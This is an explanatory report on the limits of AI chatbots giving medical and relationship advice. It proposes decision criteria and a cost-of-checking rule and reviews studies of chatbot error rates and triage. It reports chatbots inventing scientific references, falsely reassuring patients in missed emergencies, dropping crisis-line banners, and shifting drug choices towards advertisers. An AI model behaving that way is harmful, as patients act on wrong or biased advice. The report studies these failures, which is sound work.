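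Nobody knows that the current model is safe if it hasn't been tested. Because studies lag behind new models, there is good reason to test each new version and to give laws an expiry date. The lag is a much weaker reason to have no rules, because a new model may have new faults as well as improvements, and neither has been measured.

### What happened when people could test themselves at home

In the late 1980s companies wanted to sell HIV tests for use at home, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) at first restricted testing to professionals. Opponents of home testing feared that people who learned alone that they had a fatal infection would kill themselves. In 1996 the FDA approved a kit for posting a blood sample to a laboratory. Users rang for the result, and a counsellor spoke to those who tested positive. In 2012 the FDA approved a test that people could read themselves at home.

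That test was less accurate at home than in a clinic. Untrained users missed about one infection in twelve, while trained staff missed fewer than one in a hundred. The FDA allowed home use anyway, with a telephone helpline, because the test would reach people who avoided clinics. The World Health Organization recommended self-testing in 2016. By then, trials had shown that it led more people to get tested, and reports of serious harm had remained rare.

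In 2013 the FDA ordered the genetic testing company 23andMe to stop marketing its health reports because it had not shown that they were accurate. Customers could still download their raw genetic data, but without the company's interpretation of it. In 2017 the FDA let 23andMe sell reports on the risk of ten conditions, including Parkinson's disease, without a doctor's involvement. By then the company had shown that the results were accurate and that ordinary customers could understand them.

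In both disputes, professionals overestimated the danger of letting people learn something about themselves, but the regulator was right to ask how accurate the product was. The FDA has since extended this approach to medicines. A newer rule lets companies sell some prescription drugs over the counter if buyers first meet an extra condition, such as completing a diagnostic questionnaire, according to KevinMD's *AI replacing doctors is not the point of AI in medicine* (2026).

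A chatbot is harder to approve in this way than an HIV test, which answers one question and has an error rate that its maker can print on the box. A regulator could ask for a similar figure for a single medical use of a chatbot, such as deciding whether a headache needs an ambulance, but no laboratory could measure an error rate for advice to leave a husband.

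## The case for limits that depend on the decision

One view is that limits on AI advice should depend on the decision, whatever its subject, because medical advice and relationship advice each cover very different decisions. A patient may want to know what "haematocrit" means, or whether chest pain can wait until Monday. A husband may want help wording a message about who collects the children, or a judgment on whether his wife is to blame for their problems. Many clinicians and counsellors would let a chatbot explain the word and help with the message, but would not let it decide whether the chest pain can wait or whether the wife is to blame.

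Medical and relationship questions also overlap. Daily Maverick's *Why people are turning to AI for relationship advice* (2026) gives the example of asking which lubricant to use with a dilator after cancer treatment. Separate rules for medicine and relationships would both apply to that question.

### Where clinicians and counsellors draw the line

Drawing on a handout by Dewey Labs, Kenny Lin, a physician who blogs for the American Academy of Family Physicians, accepts several low-stakes uses: translating medical jargon, brainstorming possible causes of symptoms, summarising research or test results, and preparing questions for an appointment. He does not think chatbots are ready for triage, or deciding how urgently someone needs care. *Is it ok to get medical advice from an AI chatbot?*, published by the health-information site Those Nerdy Girls, also accepts using chatbots to explain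 jargon and prepare appointment questions, but advises people to discuss any health decision with a clinician.

Robert Wachter defends people's freedom to consult chatbots, but he wants them to skip the chatbot if they have chest pain, shortness of breath or a severe headache, according to Associated Press' *What to know before asking an AI chatbot for health advice* (2026). In the same article, Lloyd Minor, dean of Stanford's medical school, says nobody should rely on a chatbot alone even for a smaller health decision. Scott Lucas, who oversees device safety at ECRI, makes a similar point to Science News. Minor's and Lucas's advice still leaves people free to ask a chatbot and then check its answer.

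Brainstorming causes is the most doubtful item on Lin's list. If a chatbot lists migraine first among the possible causes, the user may stay at home just as if it had advised rest.

Jennifer Kraschnewski, a professor of internal medicine, cares more about who is using the AI. In Penn State's *Calling Doctor GPT*, she sees "a huge opportunity" for it to improve physicians' skills, and the university adds that current models may suit professionals better than patients. This is likely because a doctor can spot some wrong answers immediately, while a patient might have to see a doctor to learn that they are wrong.

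Counsellors also distinguish between using AI to prepare for a conversation and asking it to settle an argument. Claudia Johnson, a family and sex therapist, tells VICE that AI can help people organise their thoughts and prepare for a hard conversation, but warns that people who give only their own side will get advice that supports it. Steven Buchwald, who runs a counselling practice in Manhattan, objects to asking a chatbot who is right in an argument. In *Turning to ChatGPT for relationship advice could push couples further apart* (2026), he says the answer may reassure the user for a while but make it harder for the couple to reconcile. According to Știrile ProTV's *ChatGPT, folosit tot mai des ca terapeut de cuplu*, he would rather people asked what they might be missing, or requested three different interpretations of the situation. According to the same article, a parent might reasonably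 use a chatbot to check whether a message about childcare sounds too aggressive.

### Five criteria for sorting decisions

These people rarely explain their criteria in full. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, offer a more systematic list. They work at Google DeepMind and were writing about AI agents that carry out tasks, but much of their list also applies to personal advice. Adapted to that purpose, and with the effect on other people added, it gives five criteria:

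- Stakes: how much harm would follow if the person acted on wrong advice.
- Reversibility: whether the person could undo the action. Drafting an email is reversible, for example, but sending it is not.
- Checkability: how easily anyone could find out whether the answer is right.
- Completeness: how much of the relevant information the chatbot has, including facts the user doesn't know or hasn't thought to mention.
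- Effect on others: whether someone outside the conversation would bear part of the result.

Tomašev and colleagues also consider how far success depends on preference. When it depends mostly on preference, they want a human to supply the values. A woman deciding whether to leave her husband has to work out what she wants from a marriage before any answer can be right for her.

### When a check is worth its cost

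A simple rule can combine these criteria. Act without a further check only if

p × L < C

where p is the chance that the advice is wrong, L is the loss from acting on wrong advice, and C is the cost of checking. Stakes and reversibility determine L, which should include other people's losses. A less complete account raises p, and an answer that is hard to check raises C.

Computer scientists call a version of this Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper on pattern recognition. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (Soen, 2025) states the rule for a model that can either answer or pass the case to a person or another model. The model should pass the case on whenever its expected loss from answering is at least as large as the penalty for passing it on.

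The numbers in this example are invented, and the units are arbitrary.

| Decision | Chance of error (p) | Loss from error (L) | Expected loss (p × L) | Cost of checking (C) | Check first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild rash | 10% | 50 | 5 | 100 | No |
| Chest pain | 5% | 100,000 | 5,000 | 100 | Yes |

In this example, the chatbot is wrong half as often about chest pain as about the rash, but the chest pain advice is what the user should check. Acting on it unchecked would make sense only if the chance of error were below 0.1%. Even if the chatbot were always wrong about the rash, following its advice would cost the user only 50, which is less than the cost of checking. A single accuracy figure for "medical questions" therefore isn't enough to decide which uses to restrict.

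The simple rule assumes that the check always gives the right answer. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) describes Chow's rule as the special case in which the second decision-maker is perfect. Doctors are not perfect, so the value of the check depends on how much it reduces the chance of error. If seeing a doctor reduced that chance only from 5% to 4%, the check would still save an expected 1,000 in the chest-pain example, ten times its cost. But if a friend is as likely as the chatbot to be wrong about a marriage, asking her won't improve the decision, however much is at stake.

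Users also don't know p. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice, so people have to act on their own estimate of the error rate. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models workers who decide based on how often they think the AI succeeds, while the quality of their work depends on how often it actually does. Someone who trusted a fluent reply about chest pain and put the risk of error at 0.05% would calculate an expected loss of 50 and skip the check. The rule is therefore more useful for ranking decisions than for calculating an answer at home.

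Some checks take almost no effort. Wachter sometimes puts the same information into ChatGPT and Gemini, Google's chatbot, and feels more secure when they agree. This may catch an occasional error, but both models could be wrong for the same reason, particularly if he left out a relevant fact.

### Five decisions compared

A change to a drug dose usually needs a check. The woman who feels dizzy on blood-pressure tablets might come to no harm from skipping one tablet, but suddenly stopping some blood-pressure medicines can be dangerous. She may also forget to tell the AI about another medicine that could explain the dizziness. A pharmacist can often check the change in a few minutes.

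Using a chatbot to explain a lab report is safer than using it to decide whether to skip a follow-up appointment. The user can give the chatbot the whole report and compare its explanation with the normal ranges printed beside the results, and the doctor who ordered the test can correct a mistake later. The stakes are much higher if the patient cancels the appointment because the chatbot called the results normal, and the report may not include the symptoms that led to the test.

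Using AI to write an apology can harm a relationship even though the user can read the draft and discard it. In *Inviting a whole bot of trouble*, Mangharam describes a couple she coaches, whom she calls Giselle and Rohan. They had been together for more than ten years when Rohan began using ChatGPT to write messages to Giselle, including apologies after fights. She could tell, and she finally lost patience over a message for their tenth anniversary. Checking the wording would not have helped, because she objected that the words weren't his. Mangharam accepts AI help with the awkward first messages of dating but wants people to stop once a relationship is under way.

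Rehearsing a conversation with a chatbot can fail because the chatbot doesn't know the other person. Marie Claire's *AI Knows All Our Relationship Problems. Is That an Issue?* describes a woman who wanted to talk to her partner about race but feared his reaction. ChatGPT suggested a calm approach that seemed to assume he would respond with empathy, but he became defensive. The talk might have gone badly anyway, so this is weak evidence against rehearsing.

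The decision to separate does badly on all five criteria. The stakes are high, the decision is hard to reverse, and nobody can verify the answer. The chatbot hears only one side, and the spouse and any children share the consequences. A therapist can't verify the answer either, so the case for limits here is that the person who has to live with the decision should make it. A chatbot could still explain how divorce works or help someone list what they would need to live alone. Unless someone is in danger, there is usually time to wait a few weeks or to ask the spouse for their side.

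If a partner has made threats, safety comes first. A needless call to a domestic-violence helpline does little harm, while dismissing a real threat could lead to someone's death. The chatbot should give the helpline number at once and discuss the relationship later. Buchwald's suggestion to ask for three readings of the situation is sensible after an ordinary quarrel, but it could be dangerous after a threat if one reading is that the partner didn't mean it. A single rule for relationship advice would therefore fail some of the people who most need help.

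### Users often cannot judge the stakes

Sorting decisions by their stakes requires someone to judge those stakes before the chatbot answers, but people often ask a chatbot because they can't judge them. When two volunteers described the same brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o, only one made it sound like an emergency. Lists of warning signs help with symptoms that people recognise, such as chest pain. They help less with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, because its nausea and stomach pain can be mistaken for a stomach bug. Lin notes that ChatGPT Health recommended an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours for this condition, which needs emergency care.

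A small chance of misjudging the stakes can reverse the result in the worked example. Suppose one in a hundred rashes that users call mild is an early sign of something as serious as the chest pain, and the chatbot is still wrong 10% of the time. The serious cases add an expected loss of 100 (1% × 10% × 100,000), bringing the total to about 105, so the user should now get the check that seemed wasteful before.

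Danger can go unnoticed in relationship questions in the same way. A woman might ask for help wording an apology to a husband who reads her messages and controls her money. She sees it as a request about tone, and a chatbot that has only the draft might treat it as one too.

Some evidence suggests that people take more care when the stakes look high. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 249,834 Claude conversations from April and May 2026, using data from Anthropic. An AI classifier graded each task by how reversible it was, who would see the result and how much harm an error could do. People used Claude's output unchanged in 21% of conversations about the most trivial tasks and 13% of those with the highest stakes.

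Other signs of care weakened at the top of the scale. The share of users who substantially reworked the output fell from 60% on the second-highest tier to 52% on the highest, while the share who mainly asked for explanations rose from 11% to 21%. Shao and colleagues first describe this shift as closer scrutiny, but later warn that it could mean weaker human oversight where it matters most. Either reading is possible, because someone who asks for an explanation may be testing the answer or just taking it in.

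Their method also can't detect stakes that the user didn't mention. The classifier worked from the conversation, so it could have counted a haemorrhage described as a bad headache as a minor health question. Personal health and lifestyle guidance averaged 1.19 on their scale from 0 to 3, below software development at 1.37. Most of those health questions may well have been minor, but some could have looked minor only because people left something out.

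Software could get round the problem by asking questions to assess the urgency. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI chatbot helps guide patients on when to seek care* describes a system that picks a medical flowchart for the patient's complaint and works through its questions in plain language. In more than 30,000 simulated conversations, it chose the correct flowchart about 84% of the time and followed the steps with over 99% accuracy. But it chose the wrong one in about one conversation in six, and following the wrong flowchart accurately may not help. The patients were also simulated, and real ones may be frightened or confused.

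The same approach could work for the woman with the apology if the chatbot asked whether she was afraid of her husband before helping with her wording. Some users would find the question intrusive, but it takes seconds to answer. If the burden of a question is 1 rather than 100, asking is worthwhile even for the original mild rash, with its expected loss of 5, as long as the answer reduces that loss by more than a fifth.

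## How often AI medical answers are wrong

The rule for deciding when to check an answer depends on p, the chance that the answer is wrong. Researchers who tested AI models on medical questions have published failure rates from about 3% to more than 80%. Most of that spread comes from differences in which questions they asked, what they counted as an error, how they let the model answer and how old the model was. In all of these tests, graders judged the text of the reply, and no patient acted on it.

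AI medical answers can make false statements, leave out warnings, or reassure people too soon. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), an editorial in the journal eClinicalMedicine, describes a study of four chatbots that found all three kinds of error. Chatbots recommended that infants drink water, left out emergency precautions about miscarriage, and suggested that heartburn was probably harmless without considering the patient's history.

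### Questions that invite a bad answer

Nicholas Tiller of Harbor-UCLA Medical Center and his colleagues published an audit of five chatbots in BMJ Open in April 2026. In February 2025 they had asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek 50 questions each, ten apiece on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts rated the 250 replies and judged 49.6% of them problematic, including 19.6% rated highly problematic, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026). A "somewhat problematic" reply lacked full context, while a "highly problematic" one gave inaccurate or misleading information.

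Rediff's *Study Finds AI Chatbots Provide Inaccurate Health Advice* (2026) reports that the researchers chose subjects on which misinformation is common and designed some prompts to "strain" the models towards it. The Straits Times' *AI chatbots are pretty bad at dishing out health advice* gives the example of someone with early cancer who asks which alternative clinics can successfully treat it, a question that assumes such clinics exist. The newspaper concludes that neutral wording would probably have produced lower error rates.

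In HealthDay's *Study Finds AI Chatbots Can Give Misleading Health Advice* (2026), Tiller defends the wording of his audit's questions. He says that someone who already believes in raw milk will ask about it in language that reflects the belief. He is probably right about those people, so his audit gives a fair idea of what they would have read in early 2025. But it can't be used to estimate how often chatbots are wrong when someone asks what "haematocrit" means.

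The experts rated 32% of replies to open-ended questions highly problematic, compared with 7% of replies to closed ones. When the team asked about alternatives to chemotherapy, chatbots often said that these were unproven but then suggested acupuncture, herbal remedies and special diets. Some directed the user to clinics that sell them. A patient who gave up chemotherapy after reading such a reply could die, even though the reply contained a correct warning.

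The chatbots also gave inaccurate references, which a careful user might rely on. When the researchers asked for ten scientific references at a time, no chatbot produced a fully accurate list in 25 attempts. Some of the papers did not exist. A user who looked them up would discover the problem, but a tidy list could persuade many people that they don't need to check.

### What counts as an error

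A team at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, reported in JAMA Network Open in April 2026 that AI models were right more than 90% of the time at one stage of the cases they were given and failed more than 80% of the time at another stage of the same cases.

The researchers tested 21 models between January and December 2025 on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models included GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 and Grok 4, according to *LLMs fall short on clinical reasoning tasks*. Each case unfolded in stages, with the model listing the possible causes (the "differential diagnosis"), choosing tests, naming the final diagnosis and planning treatment. Medical students graded the replies against the manual, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*.

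Mass General Brigham's *AI chatbot lacks clinical reasoning* reports that models named the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once they had all the relevant information. When listing possible causes, every model failed more than 80% of the time. But 2 Minute Medicine's *Large language models LLMs performed poorly in navigating early clinical diagnostic uncertainty* explains that the researchers counted any answer that was not fully correct as a failure, so a list missing one cause would count the same as a list that was entirely wrong.

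The early stage is closer to the position of someone at home, who has symptoms but no test results. They don't need a complete list of possible causes, though. A user with a headache may die if the chatbot leaves out a haemorrhage, while leaving out a rare and harmless cause does no harm. The failure rate treats these omissions alike, so it can't be used as p. Nor can the 90% success rate, because it depends on test results the user doesn't have. Marc Succi, who led the work, concludes more narrowly that these models are not ready for clinical use without supervision.

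Error rates can also look low because researchers count average answers as accurate. In *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?*, Mingole, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) asked nine physicians to score 212 AI answers for validity from 0 to 5. The researchers counted answers that scored 3 ("average") or higher as accurate, and 76.2% did. Only about 56% scored 4 or 5. The error rate is therefore about 24% if an average answer is good enough and about 44% if it isn't.

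### The claim that AI errs twice as often as doctors

KTVU's *Here's how often AI ‘doctors’ get things wrong, according to human experts* (2026) reported the 76% figure in June. In October, Yesil's *Large Language Models Fail One in Four Medical Queries* (2026) reported an error rate of nearly 24% for the same four models. Both articles describe the study by Mingole and colleagues, so they are not independent evidence.

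Penn State's announcement of the study said that the AI error rate, at more than 20%, was roughly double that of human physicians. It gave no source for the physicians' rate, and the study didn't measure one. The physicians in the study graded answers but weren't asked to answer the questions themselves.

The questions came from a contest in autumn 2024, in which 34 students and staff submitted real or imagined health questions with the answers they had received. The organisers paid $1,000 for the best-rated entry and another $1,000 to the participant whose entries got the highest ratings for harm, so participants had a reason to look for good or dangerous answers. About two-thirds of the answers came from a single model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o did better, with 84.6% of its answers rated accurate, but it supplied only 26 or 27 answers. Only one physician graded each answer.

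Published estimates of doctors' errors vary as much as those for AI. *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker et al., 2023), a Johns Hopkins study, estimated that diagnostic errors kill or disable nearly 800,000 Americans each year. It put the average rate of missed or delayed diagnosis at about 11% across the diseases studied. The rate was 1.5% for heart attacks and 62% for spinal abscesses, which are rare and hard to recognise. *Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department* (2022), a review by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, estimated that doctors misdiagnose 5.7% of emergency patients.

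The 24% figure is "roughly double" 11%, but the ratio doesn't show who is more reliable because the two figures measure different things. The 24% is the share of replies to contest entries that one physician rated below average, while the 11% is the share of patients with a serious disease whose diagnosis doctors missed or delayed.

*Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery* compared human experts' and chatbots' answers to the same questions about weight-loss surgery. Graders marked 17.3% of the experts' answers as incorrect, against 5.4% of the chatbots'. They considered nearly 10% of the experts' answers potentially harmful or misleading, against just under 3% of the chatbots'. They found no incorrect answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which are now very old. But they counted answers that lacked key information as incorrect, which could penalise an expert who writes briefly. The questions tested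 knowledge of one operation, which is much easier than deciding whether a stranger's chest pain is dangerous.

*First, Do NOHARM* (Wu et al., 2025) tested 31 models on harder cases, 100 real ones in which primary care doctors had asked a specialist for advice. The best model scored about ten percentage points higher on safety than generalist physicians did. Even so, models made recommendations that could cause severe harm in up to 22% of cases, and roughly three-quarters of their errors were omissions, such as failing to order a necessary test.

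This is good evidence that the best models can match a generalist reading the same notes. It is weaker evidence about patients, because a doctor had already examined each person and decided which facts to write down. Yadav, a co-author of the Penn State study, told the Associated Press that AI models are "not as accurate as a human physician", according to KTVU. That is very likely still true for in-person examinations, but for written questions it depends on the task and the model.

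### The ChatGPT Health triage test

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues at Mount Sinai began testing ChatGPT Health's triage advice two days after the product launched in January 2026. Their paper, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), used 60 vignettes based on 30 cases from 21 areas of medicine. Each case had one version with only symptoms and history and another that added findings such as blood results.

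They then varied four details in every vignette: the patient's race, the patient's sex, whether the patient faced a barrier to care, such as a lack of insurance, and whether the patient added a misleading comment, such as that a friend had said it was nothing serious. Each detail had two options, so each of the 60 vignettes had 16 versions, which produced 960 replies in total.

ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency for each vignette. Three physicians had already used clinical guidelines to set the right level independently, and they agreed closely. In half the vignettes, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The best-known results come from the other half, where they accepted only one.

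| Correct advice | Vignettes | Replies | Replies that gave the correct advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department | 4 | 64 | 48.4% |

In 33 of 64 emergency replies (51.6%), ChatGPT Health told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It triaged 35% of minor cases correctly, a figure some secondary accounts misreport as its error rate. It over-triaged the other 64.8%, mostly by suggesting a doctor's appointment within weeks, and never sent any of these patients to an emergency department.

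The four emergency vignettes covered only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, each with and without test results. Of the 33 errors, 28 were in the asthma vignettes, where the patient had used a rescue inhaler four times without relief. In the version with test results, carbon dioxide was building up in the blood, which can mean that an asthma patient is no longer breathing well enough. ChatGPT Health mentioned this but added that the patient was "still speaking in full sentences", and in 13 of 16 replies it advised seeing a doctor within a day or two.

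All five errors on ketoacidosis came in the version with blood results. When ChatGPT Health had only the symptoms, it sent the patient to the emergency department every time. The blood results showed a mild case, and some replies treated the normal potassium level as reassuring. The extra data gave ChatGPT Health more reasons to reassure, which matters because the service invites people to connect their medical records. Across all the single-answer vignettes, though, extra data improved accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%, mostly because ChatGPT Health sent fewer people with minor illnesses to a doctor.

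The researchers separately tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health did not under-triage any of them in 128 replies. Including these with the asthma and ketoacidosis cases lowers the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%, so the 52% figure depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers chose. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that ChatGPT Health is weak on conditions where the danger comes from how the illness is developing. Their results fit that explanation, but they are based on only two such conditions.

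In the borderline vignettes, misleading comments from friends or family raised the share of replies in which the recommendation shifted from 3.3% to 13.3%. Race and sex had no significant effect overall, but the numbers were too small to rule one out. The data were compatible with an under-triage rate up to 14 percentage points higher for Black patients.

The results on suicide were at least as worrying. In one vignette, a 27-year-old had thought about taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health displayed its crisis-line banner in all 16 replies when the patient described only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when the patient added normal blood results, which have no bearing on whether someone needs a crisis line. The banner appeared in only four of the 14 suicide vignettes.

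### Whether the test format caused the errors

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) then examined how much of the 52% came from the test itself. They object that ChatGPT Health had to answer with a letter from A to D, could use only the information in the message, and could not ask a question first. People who use a chatbot at home impose none of these rules. The researchers work at Macquarie University in Australia and for the New South Wales health service, and declare no competing interests.

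They began with 17 cases of their own, written with AI assistance under a physician's direction. Five models gave the right level of care in 63.6% of replies under the exam-like rules and 70.1% when they received ordinary patient messages. For three models, the format made a much larger difference in one asthma case, which the team ran 25 times in each form. Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the letter for emergency care, but recommended emergency care all 25 times when it could answer in prose. GPT-5.2 was right 4 times when it had to choose a letter and 25 times in prose, and Gemini 3 Flash was right 6 and 25 times. Two Claude models were right every time in both forms.

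Based on these results, the team blamed the format and "not model capability" in the title of the first version they published. They then ran a second experiment on the original 60 vignettes, with six models and four combinations of wording and answer format, and the effect reversed.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Correct, all 60 vignettes | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
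| Original | Letter, under the original rules | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Prose | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Prose | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

With the patient's wording, the models now did worse when they answered in prose than when they chose a letter. The paper therefore dropped its general claim that natural conversation improves the models' performance, and added "not only" to its title.

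Much of the difference seems to come from how prose replies are scored. Two AI judges assigned each prose reply to one of the four levels. Every reply they counted as missing an emergency advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. A typical reply to the symptoms of ketoacidosis told the patient to check glucose and ketones at once, see a doctor that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or no meter was available. The judges were instructed to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions, so they recorded the less urgent level.

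About 60% of the prose replies contained conditions of this kind, and 37% asked the patient a question. A physician reviewed 23 of the replies, a small sample that the team had deliberately filled with difficult cases, and considered 20 safe. A conditional reply is also safe only if the patient can follow it. It would work well for someone who has a glucose meter and reads to the end, but someone whose ketoacidosis is causing confusion might stop reading at "see a doctor today".

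The reply shows that the 52% rate of missed emergencies does not apply to AI in general, but it doesn't rule out that rate for ChatGPT Health. The team could not test ChatGPT Health because OpenAI did not offer it in Australia. They tested other models, including GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, while ChatGPT Health had run on the smaller GPT-5 mini.

The asthma case with test results separates the two explanations fairly well. ChatGPT Health got it wrong in 13 of 16 replies, including on the plainest version, which had no misleading comment and no obstacle to care. On the original prompt, with the same letters and rules, the six models sent the patient to the emergency department in all 12 runs. The format was the same, so it can't explain the difference. The cause was probably a weaker model or the way OpenAI had set up the product.

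However, all the models did badly in every format on the asthma case without test results. The physician who reviewed the replies did not accept that the emergency department was the only defensible answer, but Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay care in any of the cases that ChatGPT Health missed. Some of what their study counts as AI error may therefore be disagreement between doctors.

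Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledged in their paper that a forced choice might hide more hedged advice. They also argued that real users would describe their symptoms less clearly than a doctor's vignette does, so the chatbot would probably do no better with them. The Australian team replies that real users can also answer questions. They propose an experiment with scripted answers, which would be a better test than either team's because a chatbot could ask whether the inhaler had helped before giving its advice.

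### Older models and newer ones

Several of these tests, like the Oxford trial, used models that are now out of date. Tiller's team tested chatbots 14 months before publication. The October report of a one-in-four failure rate was based on replies from autumn 2024, two years earlier, and did not mention the date.

Error rates can differ greatly between older and newer models. *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of Ada Health and WebMD* (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the details of 37 emergency department patients. GPT-3.5 gave unsafe triage advice in 41% of cases and GPT-4 in 22%. GPT-4 was already on sale, so someone who read only the GPT-3.5 figure would have greatly overestimated the newer model's rate of unsafe advice.

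In July 2026, Xiao, Liao and colleagues put 150 questions about breathing problems to three chatbots through the websites that patients use (*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, 2026). A third of the questions described emergencies, a third described problems that needed attention within about three days, and the rest were minor or educational. Two respiratory physicians graded the chatbots' prose answers without knowing which chatbot had written them, using standards that an expert panel had set in advance.

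| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinically acceptable replies | 88.0% | 81.3% | 74.0% |
| Replies with a major safety error | 3.3% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Emergencies under-triaged | 8.0% | 16.0% | 22.0% |
| Same clinical advice when asked again | 94.0% | 89.3% | 84.7% |

The 8% rate for ChatGPT-5.5 is far below the 52% for ChatGPT Health in January, but the cases and scoring rules were different, so the difference does not show how much chatbots have improved. Comparing the three chatbots with one another is safer. Grok 4.1 understated emergencies nearly three times as often as ChatGPT-5.5, but with 50 emergency questions, the three chatbots' rates are based on only 4, 8 and 11 replies.

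The chatbots could also give different advice when asked the same question some days later. Grok 4.1 gave inconsistent answers to about one question in seven. Xiao and colleagues would let the chatbots help with some low-risk education, but not decide alone on emergency triage, medication changes or oxygen settings. Newer models released since July may have lower error rates on these questions.

AI developers publish health scores for their own models sooner than independent researchers can. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) contains 5,000 health conversations, each with a doctor-written list of what a good reply should include or avoid. Another OpenAI model checks each reply against its list and awards points. OpenAI reported that its o3 model earned 60% of the available points, against 32% for GPT-4o. A reply can lose points for an omission that harms nobody, so o3's score doesn't mean that 40%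 of its replies were wrong.

A developer's own test also doesn't guarantee that its product will answer correctly. According to Ramaswamy and colleagues, OpenAI developed ChatGPT Health alongside HealthBench, which covers emergency triage, but the service still missed the asthma attack.

Researchers who release their questions let other people repeat a test on newer models, as the Australian team did. But developers can then train on the questions, so a later improvement might come partly from that training.

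### Advertisements

A company could influence medical advice without making it wrong by any of these measures. In a study in The Lancet Digital Health, AI models chose a drug 48% of the time when it was advertised and 35% of the time when it wasn't. If both drugs suited the patient, a grader checking for mistakes would find none, even though the advertisement would have shifted about 13 in every 100 choices to the advertiser's drug.

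If the advertised drug is as good as the alternative but costs more, the patient or insurer loses money. If it has worse side effects for that patient, the advice is also less safe. Nobody could tell from a single reply whether the advertisement changed the recommendation, because the model might have recommended the same drug anyway. To find out, researchers have to ask the same question many times with and without the advertisement, which ordinary accuracy tests do not do.

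### From a failed vignette to a misled user

Researchers fill their tests with dangerous cases to find faults, so a chatbot that fails half the emergency vignettes in a test does not necessarily mislead half of its users, or even half of those with an emergency. Emergencies made up a third of the questions used by Xiao and colleagues, who say that their mix does not represent what patients ask. Real users also ask about insurance, lab reports and colds.

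A person comes to harm only if they have a condition the chatbot handles badly and describe it in a way that leads to a wrong reply. They must then believe the reply and act on it, without a relative, a doctor or worsening symptoms changing their mind in time.

Some invented numbers show how far this can reduce the rate. Suppose that one health question in a thousand describes an emergency, and that the chatbot understates the urgency of 8% of those, as ChatGPT-5.5 did with breathing problems. That would be 8 of every 100,000 replies. If half of those users followed the advice and nobody stepped in, the chatbot would delay care for 4 people per 100,000 replies.

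That share is tiny, but OpenAI says more than 40 million people ask ChatGPT about healthcare every day. If each asked one question, 4 in 100,000 would be 1,600 people a day. The true number could be much lower or higher, since nobody has published the share of questions that describe emergencies or the share of users who follow the advice.

The vignettes can also make a chatbot look safer than it is. A doctor who writes a case includes the important facts, but a patient may leave one out, as happened in the Oxford trial.

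## Whether people decide better about their health with a chatbot

To find out whether people decide better with a chatbot, researchers have to score the person's decision as well as the chatbot's reply. The Oxford trial is the largest study to have done this.

### How the Oxford trial worked

Three doctors wrote ten short cases, ranging from a common cold to a blood clot in the lung and a subarachnoid haemorrhage. They revised each case until they all agreed on the right next step. Four other doctors, who did not know those answers, listed the conditions each case might suggest. The cases also included irrelevant details about the patient's lifestyle and medical history, so participants had to work out which details mattered.

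Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, randomly divided 1,298 UK adults into four groups. One group used GPT-4o, one used Llama 3, and one used Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and most chose a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each person worked through up to two cases between August and October 2024, until every group had supplied 600 responses.

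For each case, participants chose which of five services the patient needed: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. They also named the conditions that had influenced their choice, and the researchers counted this answer as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list. The team then put the same cases and questions directly to the models, 60 times per case.

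| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right next step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Average of the three models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a chatbot | at most 34.5% | at most 44.2% |
| People using their usual sources | 47% | about 43% |

The control group's 47% comes from heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, and it fits the odds that the paper reports.

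### No better on the next step, worse on the cause

People chose the right next step about 43% of the time, with or without a chatbot. Random guessing among the five options would have been right 20% of the time. With 600 responses in each group, the study could have missed a real difference of up to about six percentage points. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the cases were.

Someone who copied the models' own triage choices would have been right 56% of the time, about 13 points above the control group. With Llama 3, the gain would have been about six points. Part of the disappointing result therefore comes from the models' weakness at triage, which better communication could not have fixed.

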